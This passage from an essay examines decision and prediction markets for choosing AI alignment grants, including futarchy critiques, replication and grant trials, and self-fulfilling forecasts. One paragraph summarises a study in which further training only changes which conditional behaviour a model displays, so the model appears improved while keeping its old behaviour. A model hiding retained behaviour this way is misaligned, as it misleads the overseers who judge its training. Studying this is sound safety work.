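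Other defenders argue that the objection fails when the price alone determines the choice. Suppose a trader thinks an agenda has a 40% chance, and its rival stands at 50%. Bidding the agenda up to 45% is nearly free, because the bet will count only if somebody better informed pushes the price higher. But a trader who pushes it past 50% causes the grant and is left with contracts worth 40 cents that cost more than 50. They conclude that the losing agendas may be overpriced, but the winner should still be the best choice. This is a good defence of the ranking at the moment of decision, but it is less useful to a funder who wants to compare the gains from several grants, because some of the prices may be wrong.

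Dynomight replies that traders have different information, so a high closing price is itself evidence that an agenda is good. Dynomight adds that defenders should state exactly which assumptions remove the bias. A critique from January 2026 goes further and calls futarchy parasitic on the organisation it governs. Its example is a market that approves an expensive bronze bull in Times Square because traders think that only a thriving country would build one. The public then pays for the statue so that traders can bet on the economy.

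An alignment funder might face the same problem with a lavish conference. Suppose it measures success by whether the field makes a major advance, which has a 60% chance if the field is strong and a 20% chance if it is weak. Strong and weak are equally likely, and the conference wastes time, lowering either chance by two percentage points. If traders expect the market to approve the conference 70% of the time in a strong field and 30% in a weak one, they will price success at 46% with the conference and 32% without it. The true chances are 38% with it and 40% without it.

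This bias can last only if approval reveals something about the field that traders can't already see. If everyone had the same evidence, anyone could profit by selling contracts worth 38 cents for 46. Even on the critique's account, the bias shrinks as traders become better informed, but a funder with well-informed traders who agree has little need for a market. The critique is strongest against broad measures of success, which depend mainly on things a single grant can't change.

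The critique also extends to lotteries. *Decision Selection Bias* suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the proposals that the market has approved, to get a fair estimate of what happens without them. A reader asked whether the bets would have to count only in the random cases, and the numbers for Agenda A support that objection. If the funder rejects A after every bad pilot and after 5% of good ones, only about 3% of rejections follow a good pilot, so the estimate remains almost as biased as before.

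*No, Futarchy Doesn't Have an EDT Flaw* proposes that the funder choose at random 0.1% of the time and cancel the bets the other 99.9%, when it can use the prices as it likes. (EDT is evidential decision theory, which ranks actions by what they are evidence for.) According to the critique, this makes prices very cheap to manipulate. If the bets counted only 1% of the time, the researcher in the earlier example, who could win a grant by spending about $900 to raise its price, would spend only about $9 on average.

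A subsidy 100 times as large would restore the average cost to $900. A funder could afford this by running 100 markets and announcing that only one, drawn at random, would count. Traders could use the same money in all 100, and the funder's total risk would be the same as for 100 ordinary markets. In 2022, Dynomight similarly suggested funding a random 5% of proposed trials and using the forecasts for the other 95% to guide decisions.

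Astral Codex Ten suggests a fix that needs no lottery, which is to add a second set of markets to forecast the conditional prices on the eve of the decision. By then A's pilot will have finished. Traders today would expect A's price to be 50% with probability 0.4 and 10% with probability 0.6, an average of 26%. This works only if the eve-of-decision price is accurate after a bad pilot, when nearly everyone expects A's market to be cancelled. It also does not remove any bias from facts that the funder knows and traders still don't.

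### What a grantmaker could arrange

A funder that makes grants in rounds, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund does, could easily announce a decision date, close the markets that day and include waiting as an option. Coefficient Giving's fastest grants leave little time for a pilot to produce new evidence, but also little time for anyone to trade.

It is harder to remove the funder's information advantage over traders. The funder can't publish confidential references, and letting its grantmakers trade on them would give them a financial interest in their own decisions. Publishing the staff's own probability for each agenda would reveal much of what they know without either problem.

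Few funders would base a large grant on prices alone, and they would be right not to, because a typical agenda market has 29 traders. Using prices to allocate a small experimental budget is more realistic, particularly if the funder has already shortlisted agendas it considers about equally good. A weighted lottery among ten such proposals would lose little expected value. It would also produce results for some agendas with low market prices, and the funder needs those results to learn whether low prices are accurate.

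For most grants, the easiest remedy is to change the question. Experts in a survey or an AI forecaster can estimate an agenda's chance of success assuming the funder picked it by lottery today, before seeing the pilot. For Agenda A, the correct answer is 26%. Unless the lottery is real, market traders would lose money by answering that question, because they would have to ignore what a grant would reveal about the pilot. Survey respondents with no stake in the grant don't have that reason to distort their answers, but the funder can still check those answers only for the agendas it backs.

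## Trials in which markets chose studies, grants or projects

A few organisers have used markets to choose real studies, grants or projects and then checked how the choices turned out. The markets covered published social science experiments, cryptocurrency projects, small charitable projects and student research on AI safety. None of the markets compared whole alignment agendas.

### Choosing which studies to repeat

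Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, used a market to choose which published experiments to repeat. They started with 44 papers published in *PNAS* from 2015 to 2018, all reporting experiments on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They dropped three that they couldn't feasibly repeat and took one main finding from each of the other 41.

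In a survey, 162 social scientists estimated each finding's chance of replicating, and they then traded in the market. Each trader received tokens worth $50, for a total of about $200 per study, and together they made 4,412 trades. They knew in advance that the team would repeat the 12 studies with the highest final prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two drawn at random from the 17 in between.

Each study in the middle had a 2 in 17 chance of selection, so the team multiplied the payoffs on it by 8.5 to preserve traders' incentive to bet honestly. The replications had on average 3.5 times as many participants as the original studies, and a 90% chance of detecting an effect two-thirds as big as the one first reported.

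| Group | Studies repeated | Replicated | Rate (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest prices | 12 | 10 | 83% (52% to 98%) |
| Random draw from the middle | 2 | 0 | – |
| Lowest prices | 12 | 4 | 33% (10% to 65%) |
| All | 26 | 14 | 54% (33% to 73%) |

The prices correlated with the outcomes at 0.51 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.71). Holzmeister and colleagues call this "suggestive evidence" because the p-value was 0.008, and they had decided beforehand to call a result significant only below 0.005. The difference between the top and bottom groups was also suggestive (p = 0.036). A funder who knew only which of the three groups each study belonged to would get an AUC of 0.75, counting ties as half. That is close to the 0.76 that forecasters achieved in SCORE, where their prices didn't decide anything.

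The selection rule probably made the market look a little better than it would on a random sample, because studies with extreme prices should be the easiest to tell apart. Only two of the 17 studies in the middle were tested, and both failed. Since each of them represents 8.5 studies, a weighted estimate would put the replication rate of all 41 at 34%, compared with an average price of 58%, but two studies are far too few to support that estimate. A funder who runs a small lottery will have the same difficulty learning about agendas with mid-range prices.

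The survey did nearly as well as the market. Its averages had a correlation of 0.48 with the outcomes and 0.90 with the market's prices, so it ranked the studies in much the same order. A funder who only wanted a ranking of these studies could have used the survey alone. The market had a smaller average error (0.35 compared with 0.42), but forecasters can lower that error by exaggerating. If a forecaster knows that a study has a 70% chance of replicating, their expected error is 0.42 if they forecast 70% and only 0.30 if they forecast 100%. The Brier score doesn't have this flaw, and the market's lead on it (0.188 compared with 0.202) could be luck.

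The market's success also depends on how replication is defined. Traders bet on the usual test of significance. At a reviewer's suggestion, Holzmeister and colleagues also tried a test of whether the new effect is compatible with the original one, given the uncertainty in both. Grading the market by that test would make its ranking look backwards, because only six of the 12 highest-priced studies passed, compared with nine of the 12 lowest-priced. A small original study passes easily because it measures its effect so imprecisely that almost any new result is compatible with it.

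Some of the original authors had worried that the Covid pandemic might have changed how people behaved in their experiments. The forecasters gave their opinions on this for each study, but those opinions had almost no correlation (0.01) with which studies replicated. This is discouraging for alignment, where many results have to hold up on AI systems quite unlike those in the original experiments.

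These traders had an easier task in one important way than traders in a market on grants, who have to account for the fact that a grant is meant to change an agenda's chances of success. Repeating a study doesn't change whether its finding is true, so these traders could ignore the effect of selection. The team also had no confidential references or pilot results for traders to infer from its choices.

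Holzmeister and colleagues point out that someone still has to decide what a decision market is for. If the aim were to find unreliable results, a funder could repeat only the 12 studies with the lowest prices. Eight of those failed to replicate, compared with the five or six expected at the trial's average failure rate, so the market would have saved some money, but not much.

The LessWrong user niplav similarly opened markets on the results of randomised self-experiments that hadn't happened yet, then ran two of them. One tested the Pomodoro method of working in timed sessions and the other tested vitamin D₃. The markets' logarithmic scores were −0.326 and −0.333, equivalent to giving a typical outcome a probability of about 72%. A perfect score is 0, and always forecasting 50% would score −0.69. niplav calculated that the results were 0.87 bits of evidence in favour of futarchy, which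 would not quite double the odds, but called the calculation very bad statistical practice.

### A market against a grants council

Optimism, a cryptocurrency project, has tested a market on actual grants. It oversees a group of blockchains called the Superchain and wanted to increase their "total value locked", the dollar value of the assets deposited in applications on them. In spring 2025, a market and Optimism's usual grants council each chose five projects from the same list of 22. Each winning project would get 100,000 OP, Optimism's own currency.

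According to Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings*, the market attracted 430 forecasters, who made 5,898 trades. Optimism had first removed 4,122 suspected bots, about nine in ten of the accounts that signed up. Forecasters traded with free play money, so anyone with many accounts could have multiplied their influence. Only 11% of the 430 forecasters already belonged to Optimism's community, even though members got extra play money and probably knew more about the projects.

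The market and the council shared two of their five picks, Rocket Pool and SuperForm. Two random sets of five would share at least two projects about 31% of the time. The market's and council's published top tens are better evidence that they judged the projects similarly. Seven projects appear in both lists (Optimism counts six), and an overlap of seven or more would happen by chance only about 5% of the time.

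Over the next 84 days, total value locked grew by about $32.5 million more in the market's picks than in the council's. Most of that difference came from one project, Balancer & Beets. The council ranked it sixth, and two more points on its scale would have put the project in the top five. If both sets of picks had been random, the project would have been in the market's set but not the council's about 18% of the time.

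The market also picked the worst-performing project that either side chose. Optimism suggests that forecasters may have been more willing to bet on risky projects, while the council's structure may have favoured predictable ones. If so, this could matter for alignment, where a funder may want risky projects that a committee would reject. But the two sides differed on only three picks each, so luck could easily explain the pattern.

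The forecasts were far too high. Traders expected the five winning projects to grow by a total of $239 million, but the actual gain was about $31 million, according to a reply from a council member. The forecasts even exceeded the projects' own estimates. Optimism offers several explanations. Forecasters used play money, so they lost no real money if they were wrong. People connected to a project could have raised its forecast to win the grant, and the markets' initial liquidity of 50 million play tokens may have anchored the forecasts. The top ten forecasts all lie between $37 million and $59 million, which is consistent with anchoring.

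A market can rank projects correctly even when its forecasts are wrong, but this ranking depended on very small differences. Polynomial got a grant in fifth place and Silo missed out in sixth, though both of their forecasts round to $41.2 million. A gap of less than $100,000 therefore decided a grant, even though the winning forecasts were too high by more than $40 million on average. A funder could treat such projects as tied and choose between them by lottery.

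Rocket Pool had the highest forecast, $59 million, but its total stayed at zero. It issues a token that people can deposit in other projects, and it seems to have been trying to increase those deposits. The contest counted only deposits in Rocket Pool itself. The market's website gave this definition, but Optimism reports that it confused people, and the council ranked Rocket Pool second. Misunderstanding the definition therefore probably wasted one of the market's five picks, and neither the crowd nor the experts corrected the mistake.

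Total value locked was also a flawed measure of success because it rises whenever the deposited assets become more expensive. A project that holds $100 million of a currency gains $10 million if the price rises by 10%, even with no new deposits. The ranking used each project's expected growth rather than the growth a grant would cause, so it favoured projects that would have grown anyway. Optimism says it can't draw firm conclusions about cause and effect because there were so few projects and so many outside influences.

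The council member who worked out the $31 million also argued that the council made "a poor control group". Its members normally study detailed plans for each grant, but this time, the member said, they had little more than names on a spreadsheet. This member also left some votes unused. Two of the council's choices apparently could not have increased the total that the contest measured. The member thought a random selection from the list would have been a better comparison.

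Optimism's foundation replied that it had advised the council to handle these applications as usual, and that any departure was the council's decision. Whoever was responsible, the trial didn't compare the market with a council working normally. It also lacked random picks, which would have shown whether either method was better than chance. Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange and Optimism's partner in the experiment, planned its own version with a different question and without play money.

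### Paying investors for good results

In an impact market, investors pay for a project at the start and receive certificates in return. Once the work is done, the funder judges the results and buys the certificates for what it thinks the project was worth. Investors pay more for certificates when they expect the funder to value the project highly, so the initial price is a forecast of what the funder will pay, minus the profit investors want. Unlike in a decision market, nobody gets a refund, and the funder judges every project that investors funded.

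Scott Alexander and Manifold ran such a trial in 2023 with projects related to forecasting. They promised to spend at least $20,000 on good results, and investors funded 18 projects. About six months later, five judges, including Alexander, estimated what each project was worth, and the plan was to pay the median estimate. Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's blog, reports that the judges valued only one project at more than investors had paid for it.

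That project was a series of university classes on rationality and effective altruism, a movement to find the most effective ways of doing good. An investor bought all of it for $300, and the judges valued it at $7,500. The teacher had expected about ten students and got 60. Alexander and Austin Chen, a founder of Manifold, then paid more than the median for two other projects they especially liked, so three of the 18 made a profit. Those three accounted for about $25,900 of the $31,000 the funders spent.

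Altogether, investors spent $33,220 on work that the judges and funders valued at between $21,125 and $31,125, a loss of between 6% and 36%. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten argued that this overstates the investors' mistakes, because the total counted the shares that founders had kept in their own projects as if somebody had paid for them. Excluding those shares, outside investors spent about $26,000, which looks reasonable given those valuations.

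The investors' choices are more worrying than their losses. They put $8,000, about a quarter of the total, into subsidising real-money markets on Polymarket. The project did what it promised, but the judges couldn't see why it was better than the many markets already there. Nobody invested in a website that presents forecasts in the style of a newspaper, but its founder built it anyway, and the judges valued it at $6,000. Investors were probably right to refuse, because he had priced the whole project at $20,000. In an ordinary grant round, he could have asked for just the cost of the work.

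An investor can turn down a good project because the founder wants too much for it, so a lack of funding doesn't show that investors thought the work was worthless. The teacher, by contrast, priced the classes so low that all the profit went to the investor, and Alexander had to offer to cover some of the teacher's other expenses separately.

Judging the results afterwards was nearly as hard as predicting them. Alexander tried to value the classes by estimating how many students would become committed to effective altruism. If 5% of students were converted over three years of classes, that would make nine people. He guessed that about four of them wouldn't have joined otherwise, and that two of those four might each do $100,000 worth of good. This suggested that the classes were worth $100,000 or more, at least thirteen times the value the judges settled on. He distrusted the method because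 it would make every educational project look far better than anything else.

The judges disagreed most about an attempt to build an impact market for investigative journalism in India. One of them, Manifold's top-ranked forecaster at the time, thought it was worth $50,000, more than twice what the others assigned to all 18 projects combined. The median valuation, which set the price, was $1,000, while the mean would have been at least $10,000. Investors who know that a funder will pay the median have no reason to back work that only one judge in five will value highly, and several alignment agendas may be work of that kind.

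This project was also unfinished at the end of the six months, so the judges had to guess how it would turn out. Impact markets are supposed to avoid such guesses. Alexander offered the founder and main investor a choice between $1,000 immediately and an uncertain payment of up to $10,000 once the work was complete. Alignment research often takes much longer than six months, so a funder would have to either make investors wait for years or make the same kind of guess.

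A limit on the final payment weakens the incentive to back long shots even more. Suppose a project has a 1% chance of being worth $1 million and is otherwise worthless. It is worth $10,000 on average, but if the buyer can spend only $20,000, the amount Alexander initially promised, an investor shouldn't pay more than $200. Alexander listed the fixed budget among the reasons why his market was "in many ways fake", and he gave the trial four out of ten. He was pleased that it had run without disaster, but he and Chen disagreed with many of the investors' choices. He considered that pretty damning, since the investors' whole task was to predict what the two of them would value.

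Chen also had several conflicts of interest. One project was a tool for calculating how much to bet on Manifold. He was an investor in it, a judge and one of the final buyers, and the tool was likely to help his company. Alexander accepted these conflicts in a small test. A funder who used the same system for larger grants would need to separate those roles.

Impact markets have not grown much since then. A second round offered certificates in projects from Alexander's 2024 grants programme, but several proposals, including one to replicate social science research, didn't reach their minimum funding by the end of the year. Manifund, which began as the platform for these markets, now spends most of its effort on part-time grantmakers and open applications. In 2026 it proposed a session on impact markets at a conference whose speakers included Alexander and Paul Christiano, who helped invent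 them, but nobody signed up.

Manifund still regards impact markets as the best system known for coordinating philanthropy on a large scale, but it has abandoned its original plan to prove them through small trials. People with the skills of a good early-stage investor are scarce, and a few thousand dollars is too little to make the work worth their time. Founders could instead set up ordinary companies, which can already sell shares and accept prizes. Manifund now plans to publish its own estimates of what AI safety projects have achieved, using imaginary dollars, and hopes donors will come to trust them. AI could also make it cheaper to price unusual projects. None of this has yet shown that investors can pick alignment research better than grantmakers do.

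### Choosing student projects in AI safety

Geodesic, a British non-profit that began work in July 2025, has come closest to testing a decision market on alignment research. In autumn 2025 it needed to choose projects to mentor in MARS, a training programme run by the Cambridge AI Safety Hub. It had nine proposals from three sets of mentors and planned to take one from each set. It opened conditional markets on Manifold and asked the public to trade for about two weeks.

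Each project had five measures of success:

- a post on LessWrong within six months that gets at least 50 upvotes in its first month
- at least 150 upvotes, if there is such a post
- a paper online within nine months
- acceptance by one of three leading machine-learning conferences within six months of the paper's appearance
- at least ten citations within a year of the paper's appearance

The markets chose a project on whether a model's original goals survive training, one on how well models can monitor their own internal processes, and one on why lessons from training may fail to generalise. Geodesic cancelled the trades on the other six. Since it took one proposal from each set of mentors, it never had to compare one set's best idea with another's, which a funder choosing between agendas would have to do.

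#### A flaw in the average

Geodesic ranked the projects by the average of their five prices. The last two measures applied only if there was a paper, and trades on them would otherwise be cancelled. Their prices were therefore chances given a paper, which makes the average misleading. Suppose two projects have the same prices for the LessWrong measures but differ on the other three:

| | Project A | Project B |
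|---|---|---|
| Chance of a paper | 30% | 90% |
| Chance of acceptance, given a paper | 90% | 30% |
| Chance of ten citations, given a paper | 90% | 40% |
| Average of these prices | 70% | 53% |
| Overall chance of an accepted paper | 27% | 27% |
| Overall chance of a paper with ten citations | 27% | 36% |

Geodesic's rule would choose Project A, although A will probably not produce a paper. A is no more likely than B to produce an accepted paper and less likely to produce a well-cited one. To compare the projects properly, Geodesic needed to multiply each conditional price by the chance of a paper before averaging, which gives A a score of 28% and B a score of 51%.

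Bolton Bailey, who ran the coin experiment, noticed the problem while the markets were open and gave a similar example. Geodesic agreed that its rule would choose the wrong project in such a case. It had wanted a score that anyone could work out at a glance, and it thought the problem would rarely matter, because a small team can usually write some kind of paper within nine months. If every project has about a 90% chance of producing a paper, the two methods will give nearly the same ranking. The rankings could differ a lot for a funder comparing an experimental agenda with a theoretical one that might not produce a paper for years.

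Traders also had little reason to get the conditional prices right. A bet on whether Project A's paper will be accepted counts only if Geodesic chooses the project and the team writes the paper. If the project has a one-in-three chance of being chosen, the need for a finished paper lowers the bet's chance of counting to 10%. Two of the five prices in the ranking were conditional in this way. The traders were also spread over 45 questions, five for each of the nine projects.

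#### Mentors who trade and a missing lottery

Geodesic let the mentors trade on their own projects. This could have made the prices more informative, since the mentors knew best what a student team could finish. But two of the mentors were also co-directors of the organisation, according to Geodesic Research's later funding application, so some of the same people wrote proposals, could trade on them and would supervise the work. If the mentors did most of the trading, the prices would mainly have reflected opinions they already held.

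A reader asked whether Geodesic would choose some projects at random, as Dynomight had recommended. The organiser, JasonB, said no, because he thought the usual distortions wouldn't arise when the options were all of the same kind and the mentors, who knew the most, could trade. That reasonably answers the worry that a choice reveals private information. But traders could still misprice the rejected projects without losing anything, and nobody will find out whether the low prices of the six cancelled projects were accurate.

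Geodesic could have chosen the project in one of the three groups by lottery without losing much. It had written all the proposals with a view to running them, so none was likely to be a disaster, and it would still have followed the market's advice in the other two groups.

#### What is known about the results

The projects began on 1 December 2025, so the LessWrong posts were due by 1 June 2026 and the papers by 1 September. At least one team seems to have met the deadline for papers. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) appeared in July and acknowledges support from the Cambridge AI Safety Hub through MARS 4.0, the round for which Geodesic was choosing projects. The chosen project on failures of generalisation had a mentor with the same initials as one of the paper's authors.

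The paper describes how a model might learn different behaviours for different conditions. Further training could then change which behaviour the model displays without changing the behaviours themselves, so the model would appear to have improved but could still show its old behaviour. The paper demonstrates this with purpose-built models, whose constructions it describes as "deliberately simple and artificial". For the market, the paper counts as a success on the third measure regardless of how much it helps with real systems.

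It isn't clear how Geodesic has resolved any of the markets, or whether the other two projects led to papers. Some questions can't be settled yet, because a paper from July 2026 has until January 2027 to get into a conference and until July 2027 to collect its ten citations. Each conference announces its decisions once a year, so a paper's chance of qualifying also depends on the month it appears.

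The complete results will still contain at most 15 outcomes, all from three projects. Outcomes from the same project will tend to be correlated, because a team that writes no paper also gets no acceptance and no citations. If all three teams do well, Geodesic won't know whether the market picked good projects or whether any of the nine projects would have succeeded with the same mentors.

### How much each trial can show

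| Trial | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Decision market on 41 published studies | Traders can separate strong findings from weak ones when their prices decide which studies to repeat | Whether a market is worth its cost when a survey gives nearly the same ranking, or whether traders can predict the effect of a grant |
| niplav's markets on self-experiments | One person can get forecasts of planned experiments from volunteers | How accurate such forecasts usually are, since there were only two results |
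| Optimism's grants contest | A play-money market can choose grants without doing obviously worse than a council, even when its numbers are far too high | Whether the market chose better than a well-informed council or a random draw, or whether the grants caused any growth |
| Impact market for forecasting projects | Investors will pay for small projects in the hope of a later award, and judges may disagree greatly about the results | Whether investors would do better with larger awards, or could wait for research that takes years |
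| Geodesic's markets on student projects | An AI safety organisation can write the questions, attract traders and follow the prices within a few weeks | Whether the six rejected projects would have done worse, or whether the prices say anything about an agenda's value for alignment |

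## Forecasts that change the outcome they predict

Geodesic gave mentors only to the three student projects it selected using prediction markets. A project without a mentor is less likely to lead to a paper, so the market prices influenced the outcome they were used to predict. When a forecast influences research in this way, its accuracy doesn't show whether the forecasters understood the research.

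### How a forecast can help or hurt an agenda

A self-fulfilling forecast helps bring about the outcome it predicts. According to *Model-based and empirical analyses of stochastic fluctuations in economy and finance* (2024), the sociologist Robert Merton popularised the term for a belief that starts out false but leads people to act in ways that make it true. A self-defeating forecast makes the predicted outcome less likely. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a disease forecast that leads to drastic public health measures, after which the forecast looks wrong.

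A forecast can change its own outcome most directly through money, since a team whose agenda has a high forecast may get a grant and hire more people. Researchers deciding what to work on may also join the agendas that look most likely to succeed. A team that sees a low price might get discouraged and give up, or become determined to prove the traders wrong. Researchers may also aim for whatever the question measures, such as citations, which raises the chance of a YES without making the work more useful.

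Other funders can reinforce a forecast or undo it. Those who treat a high forecast as a recommendation add money to an agenda that already has some, while those looking for neglected work may prefer an agenda with a low forecast. Suppose an agenda has a 50% chance of success with a grant and 10% without one, and a funder gives the grant only if the published forecast is below 30%. Any forecast below 30% then makes the true chance 50%, and any other forecast leaves it at 10%, so no forecast is accurate. If the funder instead tossed a coin when the forecast was exactly 30%, that forecast would be accurate.

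### Two identical agendas

Suppose a funder can afford to back only one of two identical agendas, A and B. Each has a 50% chance of success if funded and a 10% chance if not. The funder will choose the one with the higher price in an ordinary prediction market. If traders expect A to get the grant, they will price A at 50% and B at 10%. The funder then backs A, and both prices are accurate. If traders had expected B to get the grant, the prices would have been reversed and just as accurate.

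A very small price difference could decide which agenda wins. If agendas A and B both start at 30% and one bet moves A to 31%, traders who expect A to stay ahead will buy A up to 50% and sell B down to 10%. The first bet might come from someone who had heard of A's founder, or from someone trying to manipulate the market.

Since there was no difference between the agendas, the traders would have predicted only the funder's decisions. Yet over many such pairs, the market's prices would have an AUC of about 0.74, almost as high as that of SCORE's forecasters, so the market would seem to be good at judging research.

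The funder loses nothing by choosing A if the agendas are identical. But if B would have a 70% chance of success with the grant, prices of 50% for A and 10% for B would still be accurate as long as the funder backed A. The funder would give up 20 percentage points in the chance of success and see no sign of a mistake. A rich trader who knew B's chance with the grant could profit by buying B until its price passed A's. A trader who ran out of money before then would be left with contracts worth 10 cents each.

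Coefficient Giving provides so much of the money for alignment research that an ordinary forecast of an agenda's success may depend heavily on what traders expect the organisation to do.

Conditional markets remove this form of the problem because traders can ignore what happens if an agenda gets no grant. The identical agendas would both trade at 50%, and the better version of B would trade at 70%.

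However, an agenda can't be tested if it never gets funded. Suppose traders wrongly price the better version of B at 40%. The funder backs A in every round, so no result ever shows that 40% was too low. If the funder occasionally chose at random, B would eventually be tested, but a single result would be weak evidence. If 40% and 70% seemed equally likely to be correct beforehand, a success would raise the probability that 70% was right to only 64%, and a failure would lower it to 33%.

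### Why a stable forecast may be a bad one

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a formal theory of forecasts that influence what they predict. In one of its examples, a bank predicts that a borrower will probably default and so charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

They write D(θ) for the distribution of outcomes that results when people act on the forecasts of a model with parameters θ, and ℓ(Z; θ) for the model's error on an outcome Z. A model with parameters θₛ is "performatively stable" if

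θₛ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(Z; θ), when Z is drawn from D(θₛ)

Forecasts are stable if, once people have acted on them, no other forecasts from the same kind of model would have fitted the results better. Prices of 50% for A and 10% for B are stable, and so are prices of 10% for A and 50% for B. A forecaster who checked either pair against the results after every round of grants would find nothing to correct.

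With the funder who looks for neglected work, the same updating would make the forecast swing between 10% and 50% forever. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated updating leads to a stable point under certain conditions, one of which is that small changes in the forecasts have only small effects on the outcomes. A funder who gives or withholds a whole grant depending on whether a forecast crosses a threshold violates that condition.

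A "performatively optimal" model has the smallest average error on the outcomes it helps to produce. Perdomo and colleagues show that a stable model need not be optimal. Even an optimal model can be bad for a funder if the error measures only accuracy. Suppose an agenda has a 50% chance of success with a grant and a 10% chance without one, and the funder will back it only if a forecaster gives it at least a 30% chance. If the forecaster says 50%, the agenda gets the grant and the expected Brier score is 0.25. If the forecaster says 10%, the agenda gets nothing and the expected score is 0.09. Lower Brier scores are better, so the forecast that stops the grant is the more accurate one, because a likely failure is easier to predict than an outcome with even odds.

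*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2023) describes a similar danger in medicine. In its hypothetical example, a hospital uses a model to predict how long cancer patients will live, and gives radiotherapy only to those with the best prospects. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse prospects, so they lose the treatment, although they would have benefited more from it. They then die sooner, which widens the survival gap between the two groups, and the model still has a good AUC, a measure of how well it ranks patients. A funder who judges forecasts only by AUC could make the same mistake with an agenda that looks weak but would gain the most from a grant.

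A fall in forecast accuracy can even be good news. If forecasters give an agenda a 10% chance of success and a funder responds with a grant that makes it succeed, the forecast will look wrong.

### What happens after a narrow win

Research on grant competitions gives some idea of how much an early advantage matters. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compared Dutch researchers who had applied for a €250,000 grant soon after their PhDs and had nearly identical review scores, some just above the funding threshold and some just below it.

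| Later outcome | Narrowly missed the grant | Narrowly won the grant |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Became a full professor | 19% | 28% |

Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much further funding, a difference of about €180,000. But Bol and colleagues found no jump in publications or citations at the threshold, so the winners' later success doesn't seem to come from better research, at least by those measures. If the winners had applied more often but succeeded at the same rate as the others, about 15% would have won a mid-career grant. The rest of the increase may have occurred because reviewers gave credit for the earlier grant, or because winners had more time to write good proposals.

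The effect may usually be smaller. Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025), in *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, examined 14 programmes at six funders. Among applicants near the threshold, 20% of the winners and 18% of the others later won a grant from the same funder. That gap could be due to chance, but earlier winners also had an advantage in their model of all 109,624 applications, mainly because they applied again more often. There was no clear sign that reviewers favoured them.

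*Early-career setback and future career impact* found that losing might even help, since applicants who narrowly missed a grant from the US National Institutes of Health later outperformed the narrow winners. They received $0.29 million less from the agency over the first five years, but the gap closed in the next five. Traag and colleagues suspect that their better performance is a selection effect, because rejected applicants with weaker records may be less likely to apply again.

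These studies follow people, and nobody has made the same comparison for alignment agendas. Still, the fall in applications is worrying. If researchers stop applying after a low forecast leads to a rejection, the funder will see fewer proposals from their agenda and may take this as further evidence that it has little to offer.

### Do researchers respond to forecasts?

A high forecast can be a public endorsement, as a scientific prize is. Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021), in *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, matched prizewinning topics with others that had grown equally fast over the previous ten years. Ten years after the prize, the prizewinning topics were producing 40% more papers than the matched topics and attracting 37% more new researchers, nearly half of whom were publishing for the first time. Differences in funding didn't explain the extra growth in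 the topics with funding data. But prize committees may be good at spotting topics that are about to grow, so the prizes may not have caused all of it.

*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) found that it takes substantial funding to get scientists to work on even slightly different topics. A forecast without funding attached would therefore probably have less influence on researchers who have spent years on another agenda than on students choosing their first topic.

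Most evidence on how people react to published forecasts comes from politics. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Price as Focal Point*, reports that these effects are mixed and often overstated, and that donors and political elites respond more than voters do. He argues that a price has most influence when it is public, lasting, and credible to people trying to coordinate. Alignment funders are a small group who watch one another's decisions, so they could be quite responsive, but they have little reason to trust a play-money price set by 29 traders.

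The effect on morale is even less clear. *Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examines 6,150 Manifold markets in which people asked about their own futures, such as whether they would finish a thesis draft by Friday. The average final price was 49.4%, but only 45.0% of the markets resolved YES. If the crowd's optimism encouraged people, it didn't encourage them enough to raise the share of YES outcomes to the average price. The study can't show whether people would have done better or worse without a market.

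### When every funder follows the same forecast

If several funders use the same forecast, they may all back the same agenda. Suppose five funders choose among five agendas whose results are independent. Each agenda has a 10% chance of success without a grant and 50% with one, and further grants raise its chance only to 60%. The chance that at least one agenda succeeds is 97% if each funder backs a different one, but 74% if all five back agenda A. It is also 74% if they all notice that B is neglected and move to B together.

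Funders who concentrate on one agenda also lose the researchers who might have found a problem with it. Attention can become concentrated too. *The missing Nobels* (Agarwal, Angeli and Gaule, 2026) mentions research showing that after a scientist receives a prestigious Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointment, related papers by other scientists lose citations. The paper notes that this could still be good for science if the attention moves to more valuable work.

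### Limiting the effect

A funder could keep its forecasts private until it has made its grants. This is simple with a survey or an AI forecaster, but a market has to show its prices to traders. Privacy reduces the forecasts' influence on recruits, morale and other funders, although people will still see who received the money. It doesn't solve the two-agenda problem, because forecasters can still base their answers on which agenda they expect the funder to choose. It also prevents outsiders from correcting mistakes, so the funder should publish the forecasts afterwards.

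Forecasts at several funding levels solve the two-agenda problem, since forecasters would give both A and B 10% without the grant and 50% with it. FutureSearch's questions covered a single donor, but with several funders it would be better to ask about an agenda's total funding from all sources. In the five-funder example, the forecasts would show that after one grant to A, more money for A would add at most 10 percentage points, while a first grant to B would add 40. Funders who announced their grants one at a time would then have a reason to divide them between the two agendas. Most of these forecasts will never resolve, though, so the answers are no easier to check.

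A funder could test low forecasts by reserving part of its budget for agendas that forecasters think are unlikely to succeed, and choosing among them by lottery. Suppose it funds 20 agendas that forecasters gave a 10% chance of success with a grant. If the forecasts are right and the results are independent, five or more would succeed only 4% of the time. If the true chance is 30%, five or more would succeed 76% of the time. The grants must be as large as the forecasts assumed, or the agendas may fail for lack of money and make the low forecasts look right. Twenty full-sized grants would be expensive, so a small funder might have to combine its results with other funders' results.

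A cheaper way to keep rejected agendas alive is to encourage their researchers to apply again. Bol and colleagues suggest telling unsuccessful applicants how close they came to the threshold.

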